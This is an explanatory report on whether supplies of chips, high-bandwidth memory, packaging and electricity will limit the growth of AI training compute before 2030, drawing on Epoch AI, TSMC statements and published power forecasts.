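# Will chip, memory and power supply cap AI scaling before 2030?

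## What it would mean for hardware to cap AI scaling

AI scaling means improving AI models by spending more computing power on them. Computation is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run, the continuous computation that produces the model. Running the finished model to answer users or do work is called inference, and it also needs computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in August 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing about fourfold a year. By comparison, mobile phone adoption doubled each year at its fastest, in the 1980s.

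Growth at that pace takes more hardware every year, and a handful of companies supply the critical parts. People disagree about whether those companies and the electricity industry can keep up until 2030, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they mean different things by a cap.

### From wafer to data center

An accelerator is a chip for AI computation, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Google TPU. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the leading US designers of accelerators, but other companies manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the processors on wafers, which are silicon discs twelve inches across that each yield dozens of processors. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. Most new accelerators in 2026 use N3, TSMC's 3-nanometer family of manufacturing processes.

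The hardest step is drawing the circuits. A factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and exposes it to light in the pattern of a mask, which works like a stencil. The finest patterns require an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes in commercial volume. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel said a 3-nanometer wafer has about 70 patterned layers, about 20 of which need EUV. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry.

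A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so each accelerator also has high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), HBM's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than twice as much as the earlier H200.

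Packaging joins the processor to the memory stacks. In TSMC's CoWoS method, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far denser connections than conventional packaging. TSMC cannot start packaging until the memory has arrived, so a shortage of HBM leaves finished processors waiting to be packaged. In the methodology for its component estimates, Epoch AI assumes that a processor leaves the wafer factory about ten weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale.

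The accelerator then goes into a server in a data center, which supplies power and cooling. A data center's size is usually measured by its capacity, the most power it can draw, in gigawatts (billions of watts). An Nvidia H100, the standard accelerator of 2023, draws 700 watts by itself. It needs about 1,700 watts with its share of networking, other processors and cooling, so one gigawatt would run about 590,000 of them.

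Newer chips do more work per watt, so analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at over 15 million in January 2026. That hardware needs more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes.

### What a cap could limit

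Hardware could cap the largest single training run, the world's total AI compute, or the yearly growth of either. It could cap one of these without capping all of them.

The size of the largest training run depends on how many accelerators one developer can use on one model for a few months. Power at a single site may limit that number even when the country has plenty. Distributed training, which spreads one run across data centers at several sites, loosens this limit, and Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra that way. A developer may also choose to use its new chips for inference or smaller experiments. The largest run would then stop growing without any shortage of hardware, so a halt in its growth is weak evidence of a hardware cap.

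The leading AI developers use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.7 million of 16 million H100-equivalents. The five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half. These estimates are tentative because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between their AI labs and their other businesses.

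A developer can grow faster than the industry that supplies it, but only for a time. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in that year. If two developers held 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their holdings every year while the world total tripled, they would hold 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the world total. A limit on world supply could therefore exist for several years before it slowed the growth of the richest companies' training runs.

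### Ceilings, slower growth and higher prices

A hard ceiling is a limit that no amount of money can raise by a given date. ASML's production of EUV machines comes close to being one. Patel expects it to grow from about 70 machines a year in 2026 to a little over 100 by the end of the decade, even if ASML's suppliers expand very aggressively. But each machine prints wafers for many years after delivery, so a ceiling on new machines limits how fast wafer output can rise but doesn't stop it from rising.

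The same holds for the stock of chips. Chip sales up to the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents, and since the stock had tripled during that year, about 13 million of them were new. Suppose output then stayed flat at 13 million a year and no chips were retired. The stock would still reach about 87 million by the end of 2030, more than four times the 2025 total, but yearly growth would by then have fallen from 200% to 18%. Had the stock kept tripling, it would have reached almost five billion. So AI compute could keep growing even if AI scaling hits a limit. Epoch AI makes a similar point about a possible slowdown around 2029. It sees no reason to expect a "wall", because even with flat spending the stock of chips would grow for years and the chips would get better.

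Scarcity can also raise prices. Patel puts the cost of deploying an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years. Some AI labs signed two- to three-year contracts to rent H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, even though newer chips with several times the performance might have been expected to push the price toward $1 by 2026. Epoch AI reported that the price of GPU time rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Chips were still available, but only to users who would pay these prices.

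Prices are still an unreliable gauge of shortage, because some suppliers ration instead of raising prices. Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*, reported that TSMC's chief executive told shareholders the company would be unable to meet demand for a long time and would hold its prices stable. When a supplier does this, customers wait in a queue, and their place in it depends on how early they signed and whom the supplier prefers.

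Money can also run short. Epoch AI expects yearly investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026. Once the leading developers can no longer gain share, fourfold growth would require that investment to more than double every year. If investors refused, scaling would slow, but hardware would not be the cause. In the strict sense, hardware caps scaling only when buyers are willing to pay for a stated amount of compute by a stated date and the supply chain cannot deliver it.

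### How the blamed bottleneck moved

Since 2023 the industry has blamed a different input almost every year.

In 2023 and 2024, the bottleneck was GPUs, and packaging limited their supply. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023, and TSMC could not package chips fast enough to meet demand. TSMC then raised the capacity of CoWoS, its advanced packaging process, from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 35,000 and 40,000 a year later, and to about 70,000 by the end of 2025.

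In 2025 attention turned to power and data centers, and Patel's sequence also places them in that year. Component figures show, however, that HBM also became scarcer as packaging became easier to get. By the second half of 2025, the four big American chip designers were taking nearly the whole HBM supply.

By March 2026, discussion focused on wafers and memory. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) said the industry had moved past packaging and power constraints into a "silicon shortage phase". In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites industry forecasts of memory shortages through at least 2027.

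On December 4, 2026, Wei said at a ceremony in Arizona that TSMC had no spare wafer capacity to allocate and that late deliveries of manufacturing equipment were holding back its expansion, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 in *台积电魏哲家：晶圆产能已无额外分配空间* (2026). The Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 added in *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層* (2026) that Wei had jokingly sent customers to complain to ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research.

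The shortages overlapped more than this sequence suggests. All three chip components have been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and no shortage ever fully eased. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, found that packaging was still tight in July 2026, as were advanced wafers. Broadcom, which helps Google build its TPUs, was short of optical parts and circuit boards as well as wafers in December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

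Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years once TSMC set out to expand it, but other inputs can take longer to expand. Patel notes that a data center takes less than a year to build, and that Amazon has done it in eight months, whereas a chip factory takes two to three years and then has to wait for its machines. Chipmakers could earlier shift capacity from phones and PCs to AI, but Patel thinks they have now used most of that reserve. If Patel is right, a wafer shortage should take longer to clear than the packaging shortage did.

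### How to check for a cap

A reader can judge a claim about a cap with a short calculation that starts with a target. The target has to name a quantity and a date, such as a training run using a given number of FLOP in 2030, or a given number of H100-equivalents in the world by the end of that year.

The next job is to convert the target into chips and gigawatts. For a training run:

accelerators needed = training compute ÷ (peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × length of the run in seconds)

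Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, using 16,000 H100s for 72 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the number format Meta used, so the cluster could have performed about 10^26 operations in that time at peak speed. Meta achieved around 40% of that. At 1,700 watts per chip, the cluster needed 27 megawatts of capacity. A run with a thousand times the compute would need well under a thousand times the power, because later chips perform more operations per watt and developers can use less precise number formats and longer runs.

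Then comes the supply that goes elsewhere. Rivals take part of the world's chips, and inference takes part of what the developer gets:

world supply needed = accelerators in the run ÷ (developer's share of the world's chips × share of its chips used for training)

If a run needs a million accelerators, and the developer has 20% of the world's chips and trains on half of them, the world must have ten million. The result depends heavily on the developer's share, which Epoch AI assumed in 2024 could be anywhere from 10 to 40%. This share should be based on the chips a developer uses rather than the chips it owns. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from such companies, and much of Google's compute is unavailable to its AI lab, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing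 power is used* explains. This step is unnecessary if the target is already for the whole world's compute.

Finding the cap means comparing the need for each input with its supply. According to Patel, one gigawatt of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, requires about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer chips, 6,000 of 5-nanometer chips and 170,000 of DRAM. Together these wafers need about two million passes through EUV machines, or a year's work for three and a half machines. The chips also need packaging and a gigawatt of data center capacity. The input that runs out first is the binding constraint, and it limits the total however plentiful the others are. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a year's supply of wafers is enough for 40 gigawatts, memory for 30 and new power connections for 50. Developers would then get 30 gigawatts of working accelerators, and building another power plant would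 not increase that total.

Data centers draw on average only about 40 to 60% of their rated capacity, so a forecast of electricity consumption understates the capacity they need. The supply available to AI companies also depends on who else is buying. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four big chip designers took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Wafer factories were also busy, mostly with phones and PCs, but AI companies could outbid those customers. Packaging and HBM had few other buyers to outbid, so more supply had to come from new capacity.

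In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that power would probably limit AI scaling first, followed by chip manufacturing. But in 2026, wafers and memory ran short first.

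## Estimating how much compute and electricity AI will need

In August 2024, when the largest training runs used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI forecast that the largest single run in 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It assumed that compute would keep growing fourfold a year for six years, which multiplies it by about 4,000. The 2030 run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training run, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

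### From FLOP to gigawatts

To estimate the electricity, Epoch AI started from the 27 megawatts needed to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The 2030 training run would be 5,000 times larger. With the chips and methods of 2024, it would need about 136 gigawatts, more than a quarter of what all US power plants produced on average in 2023.

Epoch AI expected three changes to bring that down. Chips had been gaining about 28% a year in operations per watt, which comes to a factor of 4 by 2030. Developers were moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let a chip do twice as many operations for the same power. And training runs had been getting 20% longer each year. A run three times as long as Llama's 72 days needs only a third as many chips at once. So:

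27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 gigawatts

Epoch AI also estimated that the run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. The formula in the previous section gives about that number for a 300-day run at 16-bit speed and 40% of peak. With the lower precision and shorter run assumed in the power estimate, it gives about 13 million, so the 20 million is a rough guide. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's chips, the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents.

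The assumed efficiency gain is the easiest of the three to check, and so far it looks optimistic for at least one large site. The largest known AI data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1,570 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 1,700 for an actual H100. A gain of 28% a year would have cut the 1,700 watts to roughly 1,000 by 2026.

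### Four limits on a training run

Epoch AI then asked how large a run each of four inputs would allow in 2030.

| Input | Largest run (FLOP) | Supply behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2 to 45 gigawatts across several US sites |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
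| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | Time that signals take to pass between chips |

The power range comes from a series of guesses. Epoch AI expected US data center capacity to grow from 40 gigawatts to about 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, or 8 gigawatts. That would cover the 6 gigawatts needed, but only if the company could distribute training across several sites, because a single campus would probably have only 1 to 5 gigawatts.

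Epoch AI's median estimate was 100 million H100-equivalent chips for one training run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch assumed that packaging and memory, not wafers, would limit production.

Training data includes text, images and video, and is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text. Images and video might triple the supply, and developers can also use models to generate more training data.

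Latency limits how fast a model can be trained, because the model learns from its data in batches and has to finish one batch before it starts the next. Bigger batches put more chips to work at once, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from each one. Past that size, extra chips can't make the run finish sooner.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible. It ranked power as the first limit, but thought power might be easier to expand than chip production, because many companies can build power plants and the US had added capacity quickly before. Later developments have fit that caveat better than the ranking.

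### Other forecasts

Other published forecasts range from 4 gigawatts to more than 300. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted a training cluster costing over a trillion dollars by about 2030. *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, 2025), written for the think tank RAND, estimated the power needs of a single training run and of all AI data centers. The *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, projected the world's stock of AI chips. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimated US power needs for AI. Epoch AI revisited the question in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), written with EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projected the electricity use of all data centers,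 including those that don't run AI.

| Forecast | Date | Quantity | Target year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 100 GW for the largest cluster | About 2030 | Tenfold growth every two years |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | 6 GW for the largest run | 2030 | Fourfold yearly growth in compute, less efficiency gains |
| RAND | January 2025 | 8 GW for the largest run; 327 GW for all AI data centers worldwide | 2030 | Past growth in training compute and in chip supply |
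| AI 2027 | April 2025 | 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide | End of 2027 | Chip output up 1.65 times a year, chip performance 1.35 times |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | 50 GW for AI in the US | 2028 | Training needs of the leading developers, plus inference |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | August 2025 | 4 to 16 GW for the largest run; over 50 GW for AI in the US | 2030 | Growth in training compute, less efficiency gains |
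| IEA | November 2026 | 1,000 terawatt-hours a year for all data centers worldwide | 2030 | Governments' stated policies |

The forecasts differ mostly because they measure different things. RAND's two figures for the same year differ by a factor of 40 because one is for a single training run and the other is for the whole world. Three of the four forecasts roughly agree on the largest training run in 2030.

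Aschenbrenner's estimate is the exception, at about 17 times Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. Part of the gap comes from his starting point of 100 megawatts for the largest cluster of 2024, nearly four times Llama's 27 megawatts. The rest comes from faster growth. He assumed power would grow as fast as computing capacity, with no allowance for more efficient chips. His cluster's power therefore rises 3.2-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's conversion implies about 2.5-fold, and over six years that difference compounds to a factor of more than four.

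Anthropic estimates that AI in the US will need about 50 gigawatts by 2028, and Epoch AI and EPRI estimate about the same amount by 2030. AI used roughly 5 gigawatts in 2025, so capacity would have to more than double every year to reach 50 gigawatts by 2028, or grow about 60% a year to reach it by 2030.

The IEA's figure of 1,000 terawatt-hours a year is an average draw of 114 gigawatts. If data centers draw 40 to 60% of their rated capacity, that means 190 to 285 gigawatts of capacity for data centers of every kind. RAND's 327 gigawatts is for AI alone, so the two forecasters really do disagree about growth. RAND's total rises by about 70% a year after 2027, while the IEA expects electricity use by all data centers to rise by about 16% a year.

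### The case that electricity forecasts are too high

Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers since the 1990s, has seen forecasts like these fail. In 1999, Huber and Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of US electricity and that computing would use half within a decade or so. Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Masanet, Koomey and colleagues calculated that the work done by the world's data centers rose 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only 6%, because operators had bought better servers and moved work from inefficient server rooms to large cloud facilities.

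A newer problem is that several utilities may count the same planned data center in their forecasts. A developer looking for a site may ask each of them for a connection but build only one data center. Koomey, Schmidt and Das warned about this in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025). In a 2025 report for an environmental law group, the consultancy London Economics compared US utilities' forecasts with expected chip production and found that the data centers in those forecasts would need more than 90% of the world's new chips.

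That is a good reason to distrust a total made by adding up grid requests. It applies less to the RAND and AI 2027 estimates, which started from chips. A high US share of the world's chips is also less far-fetched than it sounds. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of global AI compute has landed in the US since 2022.

Measured use also weakens the sceptics' case. The IEA put data centers' electricity consumption at about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 485 in 2025. That one-year rise of 17% is nearly three times the percentage increase over the entire eight years that Masanet and colleagues studied. The IEA's forecast for 2030 implies slightly slower annual growth from 2025.

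AI's share has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI compute drew tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026. Even if the total was only 20 gigawatts, about 14 would be in the US, based on where the chips are. In 2024, Epoch AI had projected growth of about 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, which would have reached only 8 gigawatts by mid-2026.

The sceptics are still right that electricity use grows far more slowly than computing. In 2025, the world's stock of AI chips tripled, while data centers' electricity use rose 17%. Much of the gap is because AI still accounted for a minority of that electricity use, so the gap should narrow as AI's share rises.

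### Growth since 2024

Worldwide, compute is growing less than fourfold a year. Josh You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

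The total stock of AI computing capacity has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. But the stock is the sum of past sales, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to the same rate.

Even 2.5-fold growth a year would be fast enough to overtake the 2024 forecast. About 13 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025, so at that rate cumulative sales would pass 130 million by the end of 2027. That is more than AI 2027 projected for that date. Sales would also reach 100 million, the number Epoch AI thought the world would need for its 2030 training run, about three years early.

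Computing capacity at the largest sites has kept up with the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If training runs also get 20% longer each year, training compute can grow fourfold a year.

The world's chip supply is growing more slowly than the number of chips needed for the largest training run. New Carlisle's 700,000 H100-equivalents are about 4% of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. If runs get longer, the largest run's share would rise by a third each year and reach about 14% after four years, compared with almost 30% if runs stayed the same length. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and they needed part of it to serve customers. So the largest run could keep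 growing on trend until about 2030 only if one developer came to hold a very large share of the world's chips.

### Smaller training runs than expected

Developers may not want runs that large. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and fourfold growth each year would bring that to about 1.3 × 10^27 in 2026. But in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10^26 FLOP. That is less than a twelfth of the trend figure. Kaplan's figure includes post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and assist users, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong.

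Kaplan credits better algorithms. Post-training also helps. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

"Most" allows for exceptions, though. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, argued that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Other developers have also exceeded that figure. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, almost exactly on the fourfold trend from GPT-4, so the trend in the largest runs held until at least mid-2025. Kaplan's disclosure shows that a developer can build leading models without following that trend.

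It also shows that hardware did not limit the size of these runs. About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, using 49 megawatts. New Carlisle has 24 times that computing capacity.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

Anthropic's demand for chips has not slowed. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), Josh You estimated that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which costs roughly $100 million to $170 million at the $1.40 to $2.40 an hour quoted earlier. Ten such runs a year would cost 2 to 4% of Anthropic's current annual rate of spending.

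Research uses much of the rest. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how this works:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI agents did the work of ten times as many researchers with the same compute, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. The developer would also need ten times the compute to make progress ten times as fast. If this is roughly right, automating research makes chips more valuable to a developer, even if the final training runs stay small.

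Inference takes the other large part. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for it appears to be growing much faster than supply. Better chips and software have helped. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

In 2024 Epoch AI expected training to take about 80% of a leading developer's compute. It reasoned that a developer should use about as much compute to run a model as to train it. If training compute quadruples every year, then for every four chips training the new model, one is running last year's. But if training runs stop growing, the same reasoning gives an even split.

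A developer can serve different customers from different data centers and run separate experiments at separate sites. Compared with a single giant training run, this work depends less on the power available at one campus and more on the world's total supply of chips and electricity.

On that measure, the current trend would soon exceed every forecast in the table. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year through 2030, they would add up to about 2.1 billion H100-equivalents. Even with chips four times as efficient as the H100, running them all would take about 900 gigawatts, three quarters of the capacity of all US power plants in 2024. Even the highest forecast in the table, RAND's 327 gigawatts, implies that growth in AI compute will slow well before 2030, unless chips become far more efficient than Epoch AI expected.

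## Checking whether factories can make enough chips and memory

AI compute may grow more slowly because factories can't make chips and memory fast enough. Wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have all been short in 2026, and the supply of each takes a different amount of time to expand.

### Wafers

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast treated wafers as plentiful because Nvidia's H100s used only about 5% of TSMC's 5-nanometer capacity and AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for more.

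That reserve is now mostly gone. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output that year and 86% in 2027, including the general-purpose processors and networking chips in AI servers. If AI took all the remaining N3 wafers in 2027, its supply would grow by only about a sixth.

One reason is that the main accelerator designers all moved to N3 at about the same time. Nvidia's Blackwell chips used a 4-nanometer process, but its Rubin chips use N3, as do Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. TSMC had not prepared for this, as its capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025, even though the AI boom began in late 2022.

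Taking wafers from phones would help only a little. By the same estimates, phones will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. At Patel's rate of 55,000 per gigawatt, that is enough for about 8 gigawatts of accelerators. Patel expects the US alone to add roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026.

TSMC can't install more machines because it has no space left in its clean rooms, which keep dust off the wafers. New factories take years to build, so in the meantime TSMC is converting 5-nanometer equipment to N3 and moving some production steps to other factories. Chiam and colleagues expected these changes to raise N3 output above 100% of its rated capacity in late 2026, but still expected output to fall short of demand for two years.

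TSMC's customers also say that wafers are the problem. In January, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he had asked cloud companies whether electricity would hold them back. They told him that they had started arranging power five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

Those companies want TSMC to build more factories, so they have a reason to play down other obstacles. Wei seems aware of this. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he joked that every customer tells him the truth about its demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth".

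TSMC has since sent its own teams to check on data center construction and power in the US. Even after allowing for power and customers' finances, it found more demand than it could supply, and it expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. TSMC said this in October while Asian chip shares were falling over doubts about AI spending, so it had a motive to sound confident. But it has also raised its capital spending, from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026.

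Most of the new N3 factories will open too late to help before 2028. On TSMC's October earnings call, Wei said a new factory in Tainan, Taiwan, would start production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter. A factory in Japan is due in 2028, and TSMC has announced another in Tainan for the first half of that year. *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* describes the additional Tainan factory as a sign of confidence that demand will last. Annual capacity for the next process, N2, should more than double in 2027, though phones will use part of it.

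TSMC's forecasts suggest that growth in computing power will slow rather than stop. In January it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a little over 55% a year from 2024 to 2029. If output grows as fast as revenue and chips improve by 35% a year, as AI 2027 assumed, annual sales of computing power would grow about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold recently. Wei said in July that growth would beat the January forecast, but gave no new figure.

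Equipment may become a problem sooner than TSMC expected. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the expansion plans. By October TSMC described equipment supply as tight, and in December Wei said late deliveries were holding the company back. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reported that Wei could not say in October whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders.

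Samsung and Intel could take some of the work. Samsung has won orders for two Tesla chips and a place in Nvidia's data center supply chain. But Wei says a customer needs about five years to choose a new manufacturer's process, design for it and reach high-volume production, so a customer that starts in 2026 would get little from the switch before 2030.

Nvidia has secured most of the N3 supply for AI. According to Patel, it placed non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did. When Google later asked for more wafers, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10% extra for 2026.

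Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia during that period, has since resigned, Wheatley (2026) reported in November in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. Colette Kress is interim chief executive, according to 东方财富网. The company is still buying supplies in advance, and its commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia (2026) announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to expand production of substrates, the small boards on which packaged chips sit.

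The shortage has not stopped Nvidia's growth. Nvidia reported quarterly data center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% from a year earlier.

### Packaging

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity as tight but easing, after it had grown almost fivefold in two years. But in July, Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

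Both accounts could be right. TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it can make, since extra packaging lines would stand idle. Packaging can therefore be in short supply even when it isn't the main obstacle to growth. Demand may also have risen between March and July.

Packages are also getting bigger. TSMC now makes packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and is developing versions with 9 and 14 times that area. By area alone, a 12-inch wafer has room for about 16 of the current packages but only five of the largest. Each large package holds more silicon, so total computing power need not fall, but the number of CoWoS wafers is a poor guide to the number of accelerators.

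Packaging has more alternatives than wafer production. TSMC has outsourced some CoWoS work to ASE and Amkor. Some of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use Intel's EMIB, which connects chips through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a full layer of silicon wiring.

Wei welcomed a newer version of Intel's EMIB in July, even though Intel competes with TSMC. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, so it gains if another company can package them. That also makes his complaint about packaging more believable. Packaging has several suppliers and needs simpler factories than wafers do, so it is less likely than wafers to limit chip supply for the rest of the decade.

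### Memory

HBM takes up more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary memory. Each chip in an HBM stack gives up storage space to fit thousands of vertical wires and a wide connection to the processor, which make the memory faster. Manufacturers also lose chips when they stack them, because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer had a 98% chance of working, only about 78% of 12-layer stacks would work.

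Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. The ratio is approaching four with HBM4, the generation used in Rubin. Their figures imply that HBM will make up about 9% of the DRAM bits customers want in 2026 but require roughly a quarter of the wafers.

Accelerators can't easily use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Patel calculates that an HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second along roughly 13 millimeters of a processor's edge. Ordinary DRAM could move at most about 0.13 terabytes a second along the same length, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Developers could still offer slower, cheaper models, but Patel thinks few customers want them. That could change if memory became expensive enough.

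Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% drop in phone and PC sales would free DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. If manufacturers used the same wafers for HBM, they would get only a third or a quarter as many bits, enough to meet about 20 to 27% of that demand. The base case was a drop of 10 to 15%, which would free even less.

Patel is more optimistic about this source of supply. He says consumer devices use more than half of all memory, but his colleagues' estimates imply that they use less than 30% of DRAM.

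Memory makers also have less reason to switch production to HBM, because ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it can be at least as profitable. AI companies may therefore have to pay more for HBM in their next contracts.

Of the three big memory manufacturers, SK Hynix and Samsung have come closer than Micron to the HBM4 speeds that Nvidia wants. Micron has bought an existing factory in Taiwan to add capacity sooner, while SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to increase output at the sites they have. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, so Patel doesn't expect much new factory space until late 2027 or 2028.

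SK Hynix forecasts that the shortage will last through 2030. Others argue that the new plants will bring a glut by 2028. Memory has gone through booms and busts before, and when companies all order factories while prices are high, the factories tend to open at the same time.

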